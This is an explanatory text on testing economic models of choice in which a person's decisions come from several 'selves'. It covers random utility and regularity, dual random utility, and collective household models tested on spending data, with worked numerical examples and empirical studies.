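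## Selves who take over at random

People do not always choose the same option from the same menu. In the nomination model, we record only which options a person would accept. We can learn more by counting how often the person chooses each option and asking which selves could produce those frequencies.

In the *random utility* model, each self has a ranking and a probability of being in charge that is the same for every menu. The self in charge takes its favourite option. Suppose a selfish self is in charge 60% of the time and a fair-minded self 40% of the time. If the person can keep the whole dollar, 75 cents or 50 cents, they keep the whole dollar 60% of the time and 50 cents 40% of the time.

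### Why a new option cannot help an old one

Random utility implies *regularity*, meaning that adding an option to a menu never makes another option more likely to be chosen. Suppose a canteen customer takes soup on 40% of days when the canteen has only soup and curry, but on 50% of days when it also has salad. Any self that takes soup when all three are available must rank soup above curry, so it would also take soup when only those two are available. Such selves are in charge half of the time, so the customer should take soup from the pair at least half of the time. The rise from 40% to 50% therefore refutes the model, however many selves we allow.

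The frequencies have to come from many occasions, though, because a difference between four days out of ten and five out of ten could easily be due to chance.

The attraction effect can violate regularity, as it did in the olive-oil experiment by Brendl and colleagues, where a partly filled big bottle made the full one much more popular. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2022) describes another violation of regularity, in a well-known study by Iyengar and Lepper. About 12% of customers bought jam when a supermarket display had six kinds, but only 2% did when it had 24. The share who bought nothing thus rose from 88% to 98% with more options. Some attempts to replicate such experiments have failed.

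### The full test

For three options, regularity is the only testable implication. Suppose the canteen customer makes these choices.

| Menu | Curry | Pasta | Salad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curry and pasta | 70% | 30% | |
| Curry and salad | 60% | | 40% |
| Pasta and salad | | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The customer takes curry 70% of the time when the only alternative is pasta, but 50% of the time when salad is also available. The 20-point difference must come from a self that ranks salad first, curry second and pasta third, so that self is in charge 20% of the time. The probabilities of the other five rankings can be calculated in the same way.

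| Ranking | Share from a pair minus share from all three | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salad-curry-pasta | Curry: 70 − 50 | 20% |
| Pasta-curry-salad | Curry: 60 − 50 | 10% |
| Curry-pasta-salad | Pasta: 50 − 20 | 30% |
| Salad-pasta-curry | Pasta: 30 − 20 | 10% |
| Curry-salad-pasta | Salad: 50 − 30 | 20% |
| Pasta-salad-curry | Salad: 40 − 30 | 10% |

These probabilities always add up to 100%, and regularity ensures that none is negative. So whenever the frequencies for three options satisfy regularity, we can find selves that produce them.

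Regularity is still a demanding condition. If the customer takes curry, pasta and salad from the full menu with probabilities c, p and s, the probability of taking curry when only curry and pasta are offered must lie between c and 1 − p, a range of width s. The other two pairs have ranges of width c and p. If we picked all the frequencies uniformly at random, the chance of satisfying regularity would therefore be the average of c × p × s, which is 1/60.

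With four or more options, regularity is not enough. The full test uses a calculation by Block and Marschak for each option x and each menu A that contains it. We start with the frequency of x from A, subtract its frequencies from all the menus with one more option, add its frequencies from those with two more, and so on. As a formula, the result is

Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) P(x, B),

where the sum covers every menu B that contains A, |B| is the number of options in B, and P(x, B) is the frequency of x from B. Under random utility, this is the probability that the self in charge prefers x to everything else in A and prefers everything outside A to x. It therefore cannot be negative.

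For curry alone, the calculation gives 100 − 70 − 60 + 50 = 20%. This is the probability that the self in charge ranks curry last, and it matches the table, where the two rankings with curry last have 10% each. According to *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), Block and Marschak showed that random utility implies these conditions, and Falmagne proved in 1978 that any frequencies that satisfy all of them can be produced by some set of selves.

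Dean and colleagues give an example with four options, three items and buying nothing, that satisfies regularity but fails the full test. Suppose a shopper buys something 20% of the time when a shop has only one of the items, and 40% of the time when it has any two. The occasions when the shopper would buy one item therefore never overlap with those when they would buy another, so they should buy something 60% of the time when the shop has all three. If they do so only 50% of the time, regularity can still hold, because the probability of buying nothing falls from 60% to 50% when the third item is added. But the probability that the self in charge ranks buying nothing last would be 100 − (3 × 80) + (3 × 60) − 50 = −10%, which is impossible.

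Falmagne's test requires frequencies from every menu. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) explains that a condition by McFadden and Richter also works when some menus are missing, but in general it involves infinitely many inequalities.

If we observe only choices between pairs of three options, we can test the model by adding up frequencies. No ranking can put x above y, y above z and z above x, so each self agrees with at most two of these three comparisons. The frequencies of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x can then add up to at most 200%. Three selves with the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, each in charge a third of the time, reach this limit with about 67% for each choice. Frequencies of 80% for each would add up to 240% and refute the model.

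### Choices that never vary

If a person always makes the same choice from each menu, every self that is ever in charge must make that choice. Selves that choose alike from every menu have the same ranking, so only six of the 24 patterns of choice among three options are possible. Second-place choice, for example, is ruled out because adding a third option would raise the probability of choosing the middle one from 0 to 100%.

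This conclusion does not hold if we record only the person's most frequent choice from each menu. A self's probability of being in charge then works like its weight in a plurality vote, and plurality can produce all 24 patterns. With the three selves that produced third-place choice under plurality, for example, the person takes z 40% of the time from every menu that contains it. The person therefore chooses z less often than the other option in each pair, but more often than either of the others when all three are available, although the frequencies satisfy regularity.

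### When the menu affects who is in charge

The assumption that the menu has no effect on which self is in charge may be unrealistic. Manzini and Mariotti (2016) suggest in *Dual Random Utility Maximisation* that tempting options could make a short-sighted self more likely to take over, and that time pressure may matter more when a menu is long.

But if the probabilities can vary freely from menu to menu and there are as many selves as options, the model can explain any frequencies. We give each option a self that ranks it first, and put that self in charge of each menu as often as the person takes that option from it. This is a random version of Kalai and colleagues' model, in which any self may decide any menu. It can explain the customer who takes soup more often when salad is available. To make the model testable again, we have to limit the number of selves.

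### Two selves with fixed probabilities

Manzini and Mariotti limit the number of selves to two. They could be the calm and impulsive states of one person, or two partners in a household, when a shop's records don't show which partner made each purchase.

If the probabilities are fixed, the share of the time an option is chosen from any menu can take only four values. If the selfish self is in charge 60% of the time and the fair-minded self 40%, those values are 0%, 40%, 60% and 100%, depending on which selves like the option best.

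| Menu | Whole dollar | 75 cents | 50 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole dollar and 75 cents | 60% | 40% | |
| Whole dollar and 50 cents | 60% | | 40% |
| 75 cents and 50 cents | | 60% | 40% |
| All three | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Manzini and Mariotti prove that, unless each self is in charge half of the time, two selves can explain a full set of frequencies if and only if the set satisfies regularity and two other conditions.

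- *Constant expansion*: if an option has the same frequency on two menus, it has that frequency on the two menus combined.
- *Negative expansion*: if an option has different frequencies on two menus, both below 100%, the person never takes it from the two combined.

The whole dollar illustrates constant expansion. The selfish self takes it from both of its pairs and from all three options, so its frequency is 60% each time. Negative expansion applies to 75 cents. The fair-minded self prefers it to the whole dollar and the selfish self prefers it to 50 cents, but neither chooses it from all three because each likes another option better.

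Negative expansion can reveal a third self. Suppose someone chooses curry over pasta two thirds of the time, curry over salad one third of the time, and curry from all three dishes one third of the time. Two selves who produced the first two frequencies would never choose curry from all three. Three selves who are equally often in charge can explain all the frequencies if they rank the dishes, from best to worst, salad-curry-pasta, salad-pasta-curry and curry-pasta-salad.

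If two selves are each in charge half of the time, constant expansion can fail. The person then takes 75 cents half of the time from each pair that includes it, but still never takes it when all three options are available. Manzini and Mariotti replace constant expansion with a condition that also covers this case. It requires that if adding an option to a menu makes the person choose another option less often, adding it to any smaller menu that contains the other option must also make the person choose that option less often.

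These conditions concern exact probabilities, so a researcher needs a statistical test to decide whether two observed frequencies differ by more than chance. A person who occasionally makes mistakes would also violate negative expansion.

### Two selves whose probabilities vary

The published version, *Dual random utility maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2018), concentrates on two selves whose probabilities of taking over may depend on the menu. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi describe this as a model in which random events determine which self owns each menu.

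The model no longer implies regularity, so it can explain the attraction effect. In the olive-oil experiment, both selves could rank the partly filled bottle last, but its presence could make the self that prefers the big bottle more likely to be in charge. But the model does not predict the direction of the effect. It could equally explain why an inferior option made the similar, better one less popular in some cases, as Brendl and colleagues found.

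The model still restricts which options a person takes always, sometimes or never. In the 2016 version, each self has some chance of being in charge at any given menu, so a person can never take more than two different options from the same menu. If they sometimes take an option from a menu, they must still take it at least sometimes when other options are removed. If they always take it, they must still always take it after the removal.

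Two further conditions complete the test. First, if a person ever takes a newly added option, that option must displace another, meaning that the person goes from always taking the other option to taking it only sometimes, or from taking it at least sometimes to never taking it. Second, if a new option displaces another on some menu, it must also displace it on every smaller menu that contains the other option.

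If we record only which options the person ever takes, this model is the nomination model with exactly two selves. For three options, it permits 21 of the 189 possible records. Allowing more selves adds only one record, in which the person sometimes takes each option from every menu.

The model rules out less behavior if a self can be completely shut out of some choices. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) allows this by letting a self's probability of deciding be 0 or 1 on some menus. Under this looser definition, two selves can again explain all 24 patterns of unvarying choice among three options, compared with six when both selves always have a chance.

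### Different selves with the same frequencies

With three options, the frequencies determine the probability of every ranking, as in the canteen example. With four options, they often do not, because 23 probabilities can vary freely but the frequencies provide only 17 independent numbers.

An example adapted from Manzini and Mariotti shows the problem. Suppose a person chooses among spicy curry, mild curry, spicy soup and mild soup, and two selves are each in charge half the time.

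| | One self's ranking | The other self's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First explanation | Spicy curry, mild curry, spicy soup, mild soup | Mild curry, spicy curry, mild soup, spicy soup |
| Second explanation | Spicy curry, mild curry, mild soup, spicy soup | Mild curry, spicy curry, spicy soup, mild soup |

In the first explanation, one self likes spicy food and the other likes mild food. In the second, each self likes one dish spicy and the other mild. Both explanations give the same frequencies on every menu. For example, if there is no curry, the person takes each soup half of the time under both explanations. Similarly, bargaining selves can swap their rankings within a block without changing the person's choices.

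If the selves in the first explanation were in charge 60% and 40% of the time, we could tell the two explanations apart. The person would choose spicy curry over mild curry 60% of the time and spicy soup over mild soup 60% of the time, so the same self must prefer both spicy dishes.

But this works only if we know there are two selves. Four selves could produce the same frequencies if each self's taste in soup were unrelated to its taste in curry.

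| Favourite curry | Favourite soup | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spicy | Spicy | 36% |
| Spicy | Mild | 24% |
| Mild | Spicy | 24% |
| Mild | Mild | 16% |

We could distinguish these explanations by observing two choices while the same self is in charge. With two selves, someone who has just chosen spicy curry would always choose spicy soup over mild, but with four selves they would do so only 60% of the time.

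*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) reviews other ways to deal with the problem. Turansick (2022) found exactly which frequencies come from only one set of probabilities. Suleymanov (2024) showed that assuming a certain kind of independence always picks out a single explanation, which in this example is the one with the four selves. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) proved that the explanation is unique for lotteries if every self maximizes expected utility, that is, values each lottery by the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. These assumptions make the explanation unique, but the frequencies alone do not show that they are true.

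### Testing one person or many

A researcher can measure frequencies by asking one person to choose repeatedly or by pooling the choices of many people. Pooled data cannot show that anyone has several selves. Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that a 60% share for one option could mean that everyone chooses it 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always choose it.

Si discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Four groups of people, each with one fixed ranking, would produce these frequencies, and so would a single person with four selves.

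Pooled data can still test regularity. If adding an option never raises another option's frequency for any individual, it cannot raise the average frequency either. A violation in the pooled data therefore means at least one person violates regularity. But pooled data can miss violations by some people, because other people's choices can offset them in the average.

McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, report a thorough test with pooled data. In 2017, 1,042 Canadian adults made choices in 32 areas, including pizza toppings, films and hotel rooms. Each area had five options, and about 40 people saw each of the 26 possible menus. Each person saw at most one menu per area, so earlier choices in an area could not influence later ones. The researchers designed some areas to produce the attraction and compromise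 effects.

In most of the 32 areas, the results either slightly favoured regularity or were close to neutral. The combined results supported regularity much more strongly. The results for random utility were similar, with weak signs that the conditions it adds to regularity fit less well than regularity itself.

Dean and colleagues found clear violations of random utility in another pooled experiment, with 1,833 people and 18,330 choices. Participants could keep a sure payment of $3.50 or choose an amount written out as a sum in words. They were more likely to keep the $3.50 when they had the full menu of 12 alternatives than when they had some of the menus with only one or two. Dean and colleagues could still reject random utility after leaving out the choices from the full menu. A longer menu has more sums to work out, so some people may have kept the $3.50 to avoid the effort.

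To learn about one person's selves, we need repeated choices from that person. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2020) asked 141 people to choose six times from each of the 26 menus of two or more options that can be formed from five lotteries. The data favoured random utility for 115 people and gave strong evidence against it for four.

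The evidence for random utility from any one person was modest. Even choices that fit random utility perfectly would have been only about 17 times as probable under it as under a model with no restrictions. For 93 of the 115 people, the ratio was below three.

A good fit to random utility also does not show that a person has more than one self, because the choices of someone with a single ranking always fit. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) had 308 people choose five times from each of 15 menus of lotteries. They found considerable overlap between the people who chose consistently throughout and those whose choices fitted random utility.

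Many people's choices also became more consistent during the experiment, although they received no feedback. In the last round, 57.5% of participants chose in line with a single ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. Some of the variation in repeated choices may therefore come from people working out what they want, rather than from selves who take over at random with fixed probabilities.

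## Selves who share one budget

In a random utility model, a person's choices vary because a different self may be in charge each time. A shopper's choices also vary because prices and budgets change. Economists have used purchases at different prices to test whether a household acts like one consumer and, more recently, whether a person living alone does.

A purchase record lists the prices and the quantities bought on each occasion. The menu on each occasion is every basket the buyer could have afforded with the money they spent. It contains far more than three options, so the 24 patterns no longer apply, but we can still ask which records would rule out a model with a given number of selves.

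### Two purchases that one self cannot explain

Suppose a shopper buys fruit and chocolate in two different weeks.

| | Price of fruit | Price of chocolate | Fruit bought | Chocolate bought | Total spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First week | £2 | £1 | 4 | 1 | £9 |
| Second week | £1 | £2 | 1 | 4 | £9 |

In the first week, the second week's basket would have cost £6. A single self who always wants more food must prefer the first basket, since it could have had the second one and £3 worth of extra food. But in the second week, the first basket would have cost £6, so by the same reasoning this self must prefer the second basket. It can't prefer each basket to the other, so no single self could have made both purchases.

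Two selves whose wants stay the same can make different choices from week to week if their shares of the budget change. Suppose a healthy self wants only fruit and an unhealthy self wants only chocolate. The healthy self might spend £8 of the £9 budget in the first week and £1 in the second.

The test for one self also covers longer chains of purchases. If a shopper buys basket A when B costs no more, A is *revealed preferred* to B. If A is revealed preferred to B, and B to C, the shopper must not buy C when A costs less than C. This condition is the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). Varian proved in 1982 that a record of purchases is consistent with one self if and only if it satisfies GARP.

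### Members who reach an efficient outcome

Chiappori introduced the *collective model* of the household in 1988. Each member has their own preferences, and together they reach an *efficient* outcome, which means that no other way of spending the budget would make one member better off without making another worse off. In a household of two, we can describe this as choosing the purchases, and the way of sharing them, that maximize

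U₁ + μU₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the members' utilities and μ is the second member's bargaining power. The model does not say how the members bargain, and μ may change with prices, the budget or anything else. Members may share some goods, such as heating, and may care about what the other consumes. The researcher sees only what the household buys in total.

If μ never changed, the sum would be a single utility function and the household would pass the test for one self. So purchases can reveal a second self only if the balance of power changes.

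With three options, efficiency would permit all 24 patterns, since the selves could rank the options in opposite orders. Efficiency becomes testable in a shop because selves who both like having more cannot rank baskets in exactly opposite orders.

### Counting members from price responses

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, derived a test from how purchases respond to prices. They used *compensated* responses, which show how purchases change when a price rises and the buyer gets just enough extra money to afford the old basket. The *Slutsky matrix* is the table of these responses, with a row for each good and a column for each price.

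For a single consumer this matrix is symmetric. If someone buys more salads as the price of apples rises, at a rate of two per £1, they must buy more apples at the same rate as the price of salads rises. This is because the number of salads they buy equals the rate at which C rises with the price of salads, where C is the least money that would keep them as well off as before. The same holds for apples. Both responses are therefore second derivatives of C with respect to the two prices, which are equal because the order of differentiation does not matter.

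When two selves share a budget, a price change can also shift the balance of power between them. Suppose apples, salads and chocolate bars cost £1 each, and each point of power the healthy self gains leads the person to buy two more apples, one more salad and three fewer chocolate bars. Suppose also that the healthy self loses one point when apples rise by 10p, loses two when salads rise by 10p, and gains three when chocolate bars rise by 10p. Then, on top of the ordinary response to the price, the rise in apples leads the person to buy two fewer apples, one fewer salad and three more chocolate bars. The rise in salads leads to four fewer apples, two fewer salads and six more chocolate bars, and the rise in chocolate bars leads to six more apples, three more salads and nine fewer chocolate bars.

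| Extra purchases | When apples rise by 10p | When salads rise by 10p | When chocolate rises by 10p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apples | −2 | −4 | +6 |
| Salads | −1 | −2 | +3 |
| Chocolate bars | +3 | +6 | −9 |

The additions are not symmetric, since a higher price for salads reduces purchases of apples by four, but a higher price for apples reduces purchases of salads by only one. However, every column is a multiple of the first. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of columns from which we can build all the others by multiplying and adding, so this matrix has rank one. Browning and Chiappori showed that the Slutsky matrix of a two-person household is always a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank at most one.

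In a household of S members, power can shift in S − 1 independent ways. Each shift adds a matrix like the one above, so the sum of these matrices has rank at most S − 1.

We test for symmetry plus a matrix of limited rank by subtracting from each response its mirror image across the diagonal. The symmetric part cancels, and if the model with S members holds, the matrix of differences has rank at most 2(S − 1), which is two for a couple. The rank of such a matrix is always even, and with n goods it is at most n − 1, because only relative prices matter and spending has to add up to the budget. With three or four goods the rank therefore cannot exceed two, and every couple passes. Five goods allow a rank of four, so this test needs at least five goods to reject the two-member model. Each further member requires two more goods, so the test needs at least 2S + 1 goods for S members.

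Another part of the result can be tested with fewer goods. When prices change and a single consumer is compensated, their purchases shift on balance away from the goods that have become more expensive. A shift in power can reverse this for a couple. But with three goods, relative prices can change in two independent ways, and some combination of the two leaves the balance of power unchanged. The couple must respond to that combination as a single consumer would. If their purchases instead shift towards the goods that have become more expensive, whichever way relative prices change, the model is refuted. The same argument shows that S + 1 goods are enough to refute the model for a household of S members.

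Browning and Chiappori tested these conditions on surveys of household spending in Canada. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and they did not reject any of the collective model's conditions for couples. For couples, they also rejected *income pooling*, the assumption that what a household buys depends on its total income but not on who receives it.

The Canadian result for people living alone does not support the idea that one person contains several selves with shifting power. But the surveys covered different households at different times, so Browning and Chiappori had to combine data from many households and assume a mathematical form for the households' preferences. If such a test rejects a model, it may be because the assumed form is wrong.

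### The smallest record that refutes two selves

In *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007) developed a test that assumes no functional form and can be applied to a single household. They proved that rejecting the model with two members requires at least three goods and three observations of the household's purchases.

Two purchases, like the fruit and chocolate purchases above, are never enough to refute the model, because each member could have decided one of them alone. Any number of purchases is also not enough if there are only two goods, since one member could want only the first good and the other only the second. Each member would then spend their share on one good, whatever the prices.

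Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen's 2005 draft of the paper gives an example with three goods and three purchases that two members cannot explain.

| Purchase | Prices of the three goods | Quantities bought | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Cost of basket 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 1 | 45 | 20 | 23 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 5 | 2, 1, 8 | 23 | 45 | 20 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 2 | 1, 8, 2 | 20 | 23 | 45 |

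On each occasion, the buyer spent 45, although the other two baskets together would have cost only 43. Suppose two selves shared each basket in some way. Each self has a favourite among the three occasions, so at least one occasion is nobody's favourite. Suppose this is the third, and that one self liked the first best and the other the second. On the third occasion, they could have bought baskets 1 and 2 together and shared each as before. Both selves would have been at least as well off as on their favourite occasion, with 2 left to spend on something one of them wanted. The third purchase was therefore not efficient.

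If both selves have the same favourite occasion, they could have bought only that basket and had even more money left. The argument assumes that neither self minds what the other consumes. The draft defends this even for a non-smoker living with a smoker, arguing that the non-smoker may value the smoker's enjoyment more than they dislike the smoke.

In the *Supplement* to the 2007 paper, Cherchye and colleagues extend the result to any number of members. Refuting M members takes at least M + 1 goods and M + 1 purchases. Their example for five members has six goods and six purchases. In each purchase, a different good costs 14 and the others cost 1, and the household buys ten units of the expensive good and one of each of the others. This basket costs 145, more than the 140 that the other five baskets together would have cost at the same prices. Six purchases can therefore refute five selves.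 Under majority voting on pairs, by contrast, the smallest known pattern that five equal voters cannot produce has hundreds of millions of options.

A shopper who buys more of whatever is expensive must be rare, so the existence of such records does not show that ordinary purchases would often refute the model. The model also leaves the selves a great deal of freedom. If we can divide somebody's purchases into two groups that each fit a single self, two selves can explain the whole record, because each can take full control of the purchases in one group. The two-member model therefore explains any record that two selves who switch freely could produce.

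The 2007 test has two conditions. Every record from two members must meet the first, and two members can explain any record that meets the second, which is stricter. Records that meet only the first are left undecided. The 2005 draft describes seven purchases that meet the first condition although no two members could have made them. *An Afriat theorem for the collective model of household consumption* gives a single necessary and sufficient condition, in a version of the model that also allows members to prefer extremes to mixtures.

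### Russian couples and Russian singles

*Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) applied the approach to a Russian survey that followed the same households from 1994 to 2003. It used eight observations of 21 kinds of goods and services for each of 108 employed people living alone and 148 couples in which both partners worked.

One utility function could explain the purchases of every person living alone, but it failed for 31 of the couples, or 21%. The collective model was consistent with the data. For seven of those 31 couples, the first two observations fit one utility function, and so do the last six, but the third is inconsistent with the first two. The collective model can explain these couples' purchases if the balance of power between the two members shifted once, between the second observation and the third.

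This is weak evidence that people who live alone have only one self, because the test was not very demanding. With only eight observations, 79% of couples also passed as a single consumer, even though a couple is two people.

### A healthy self and an unhealthy self

A longer record of choices is more likely to contain contradictions. In *A new year, a new you?*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2020) applied the collective model to single British shoppers, treating each as a healthy self and an unhealthy self who share a food budget.

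These details come from Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues' 2019 draft of the article. The data cover 3,645 people who lived alone and scanned the groceries they brought home between 2005 and 2011. The researchers grouped about 113,000 products into 85 kinds of food and soft drink, then added up each person's purchases by month, which gave 24 to 84 baskets per person.

They assumed that the healthy self wants only healthy foods and the unhealthy self wants only unhealthy ones. They classified the foods with a nutritional score that the British government uses to regulate advertising to children. They assigned 34 kinds of food with good scores to the healthy self and 24 with poor scores to the unhealthy self. They divided the 27 in between at a cutoff chosen separately for each person.

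This assumption makes the test simple. The researchers check separately whether a person's healthy and unhealthy purchases satisfy GARP. The assumption also makes the model easier to refute than the general collective model. Two selves can explain the fruit and chocolate purchases above. But if the chocolate were carrots, both foods would belong to the healthy self, and the same numbers would refute the model.

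The two-selves model exactly fit the purchases of almost 20% of people, while a single unchanging utility function could explain those of only about 10%.

For the others, the researchers measured how badly the purchases violated the model, using the *Afriat index*. The index is one if the purchases fit exactly. Otherwise, it is the fraction to which we would have to scale down each budget to remove the contradictions. For a single self making the fruit and chocolate purchases, the index is 6/9, or about 0.67, because each contradiction disappears once we treat the £9 budget as £6. The people who did not fit the two-selves model exactly had an average index of about 0.99. Random purchases rarely came as close.

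The index was higher for the model with two selves than for the model with one in about two thirds of people, but the improvement was limited. For any cutoff we choose for a good fit, the share of people who reach it differs by at most about 13 percentage points between the two models.

### How the balance shifts over the year

Under the researchers' assumption, the share of the food budget spent on healthy foods shows how much power the healthy self has. For a typical person this share was about half. On average it fell from January to March, recovered by July and then fell again for the rest of the year.

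Some of this movement has ordinary causes. For example, people buy more healthy food when the weather improves, which helps explain the recovery by July. After the researchers removed the effects of prices, budgets, advertising and weather, the share no longer recovered mid-year, but it still declined from January to December. According to the published article, these factors explain about a fifth of the fluctuations in diet quality.

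The change over the year is large enough to matter for health. Between the first quarter and the last, the share of calories from healthy foods fell by about five percentage points for the median person. That is about the same as the difference between people of normal weight, who got 51% of their calories from healthy foods, and obese people, who got 46%.

People also differ widely, which the average doesn't show. In a 2018 column about an earlier version of the study, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues report that January was the healthiest month for only about a third of people.

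The 2019 draft suggests that the unexplained fluctuations partly reflect a lack of self-control. Their standard deviation was only slightly higher for people who described themselves as impulsive (7.7 percentage points) than for the rest (7.4). The difference by income was much larger, with 9.1 points for the poorest fifth and 6.5 for the richest.

### How much depends on the division of foods

We could observe the decline from January to December in spending data without supposing that anyone has two selves. The researchers can interpret it as a change in bargaining power only because they assume that each self wants one kind of food. If the healthy self also liked chocolate, a larger share of spending on chocolate would not show that that self had lost power.

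So the evidence for two selves has to come from the fit, but the comparison with a single self is biased towards the two-selves model. For each person, the researchers chose the cutoff between healthy and unhealthy foods that gave the two-selves model its highest index, while the single-self model had nothing similar to adjust. The draft also tries the government's cutoff for everyone, which hardly changes the size of the unexplained fluctuations (7.9 points instead of 7.6). But this check measures how much the balance moves, and doesn't show how much of the advantage in fit would remain.

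Dividing the foods between selves can also improve the model's fit for reasons unrelated to health. In the extreme case, with a separate self for each kind of food, the model would fit any purchases. A useful comparison would therefore divide the 85 kinds between two selves arbitrarily, for instance by alphabetical order. If these selves fitted the purchases about as well as the healthy and unhealthy selves, the results would not support a conflict between healthy and unhealthy motives in particular.

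The division can also make the model fit worse, because what a person wants from one group cannot depend on what they buy from the other. Suppose somebody buys cream rather than crisps when strawberries are cheap, although cream is expensive that month. When strawberries are too expensive, they buy crisps rather than cream, although crisps are now expensive and cream is cheap. These purchases contradict each other just as the fruit and chocolate purchases did, so the unhealthy self's preferences cannot explain them, but the preferences of a single self who likes cream with strawberries can. The two-selves model is therefore not just a more flexible version of the single-self model, which makes its better fit for two thirds of people more impressive.

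Without the division of foods between the two selves, the general collective model would fit everyone the divided version fits, and probably many others. But spending would no longer reveal the balance of power between the selves, because we would not know which self wanted which foods.

Even with the division, the data cannot show whether the selves cooperate. The draft points out that selves who acted independently could make the same purchases. Neither self wants the other's food, so each spends its share as well as it can, with or without an agreement. In the 2018 column, the researchers draw no conclusions about what is good for the person, because theories that fit the same purchases can imply different answers.

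A single self whose tastes change with the seasons could also explain the fluctuations. Controlling for Christmas, Easter and birthdays only reduces the standard deviation of the unexplained fluctuations from 7.6 to 7.2 points. But tastes could also change gradually over the year, and a shift in taste from fruit to chocolate would look just like the healthy self losing power.

A 2022 article from the University of Copenhagen gives a similar account of New Year's resolutions, in which a long-term self makes the resolution and competes with an impulsive self until the new behaviour becomes a habit. But if habits change what a self wants, the British test may reject the two-selves model even for a person who has two selves, because it assumes that each self's preferences stay the same for up to seven years.
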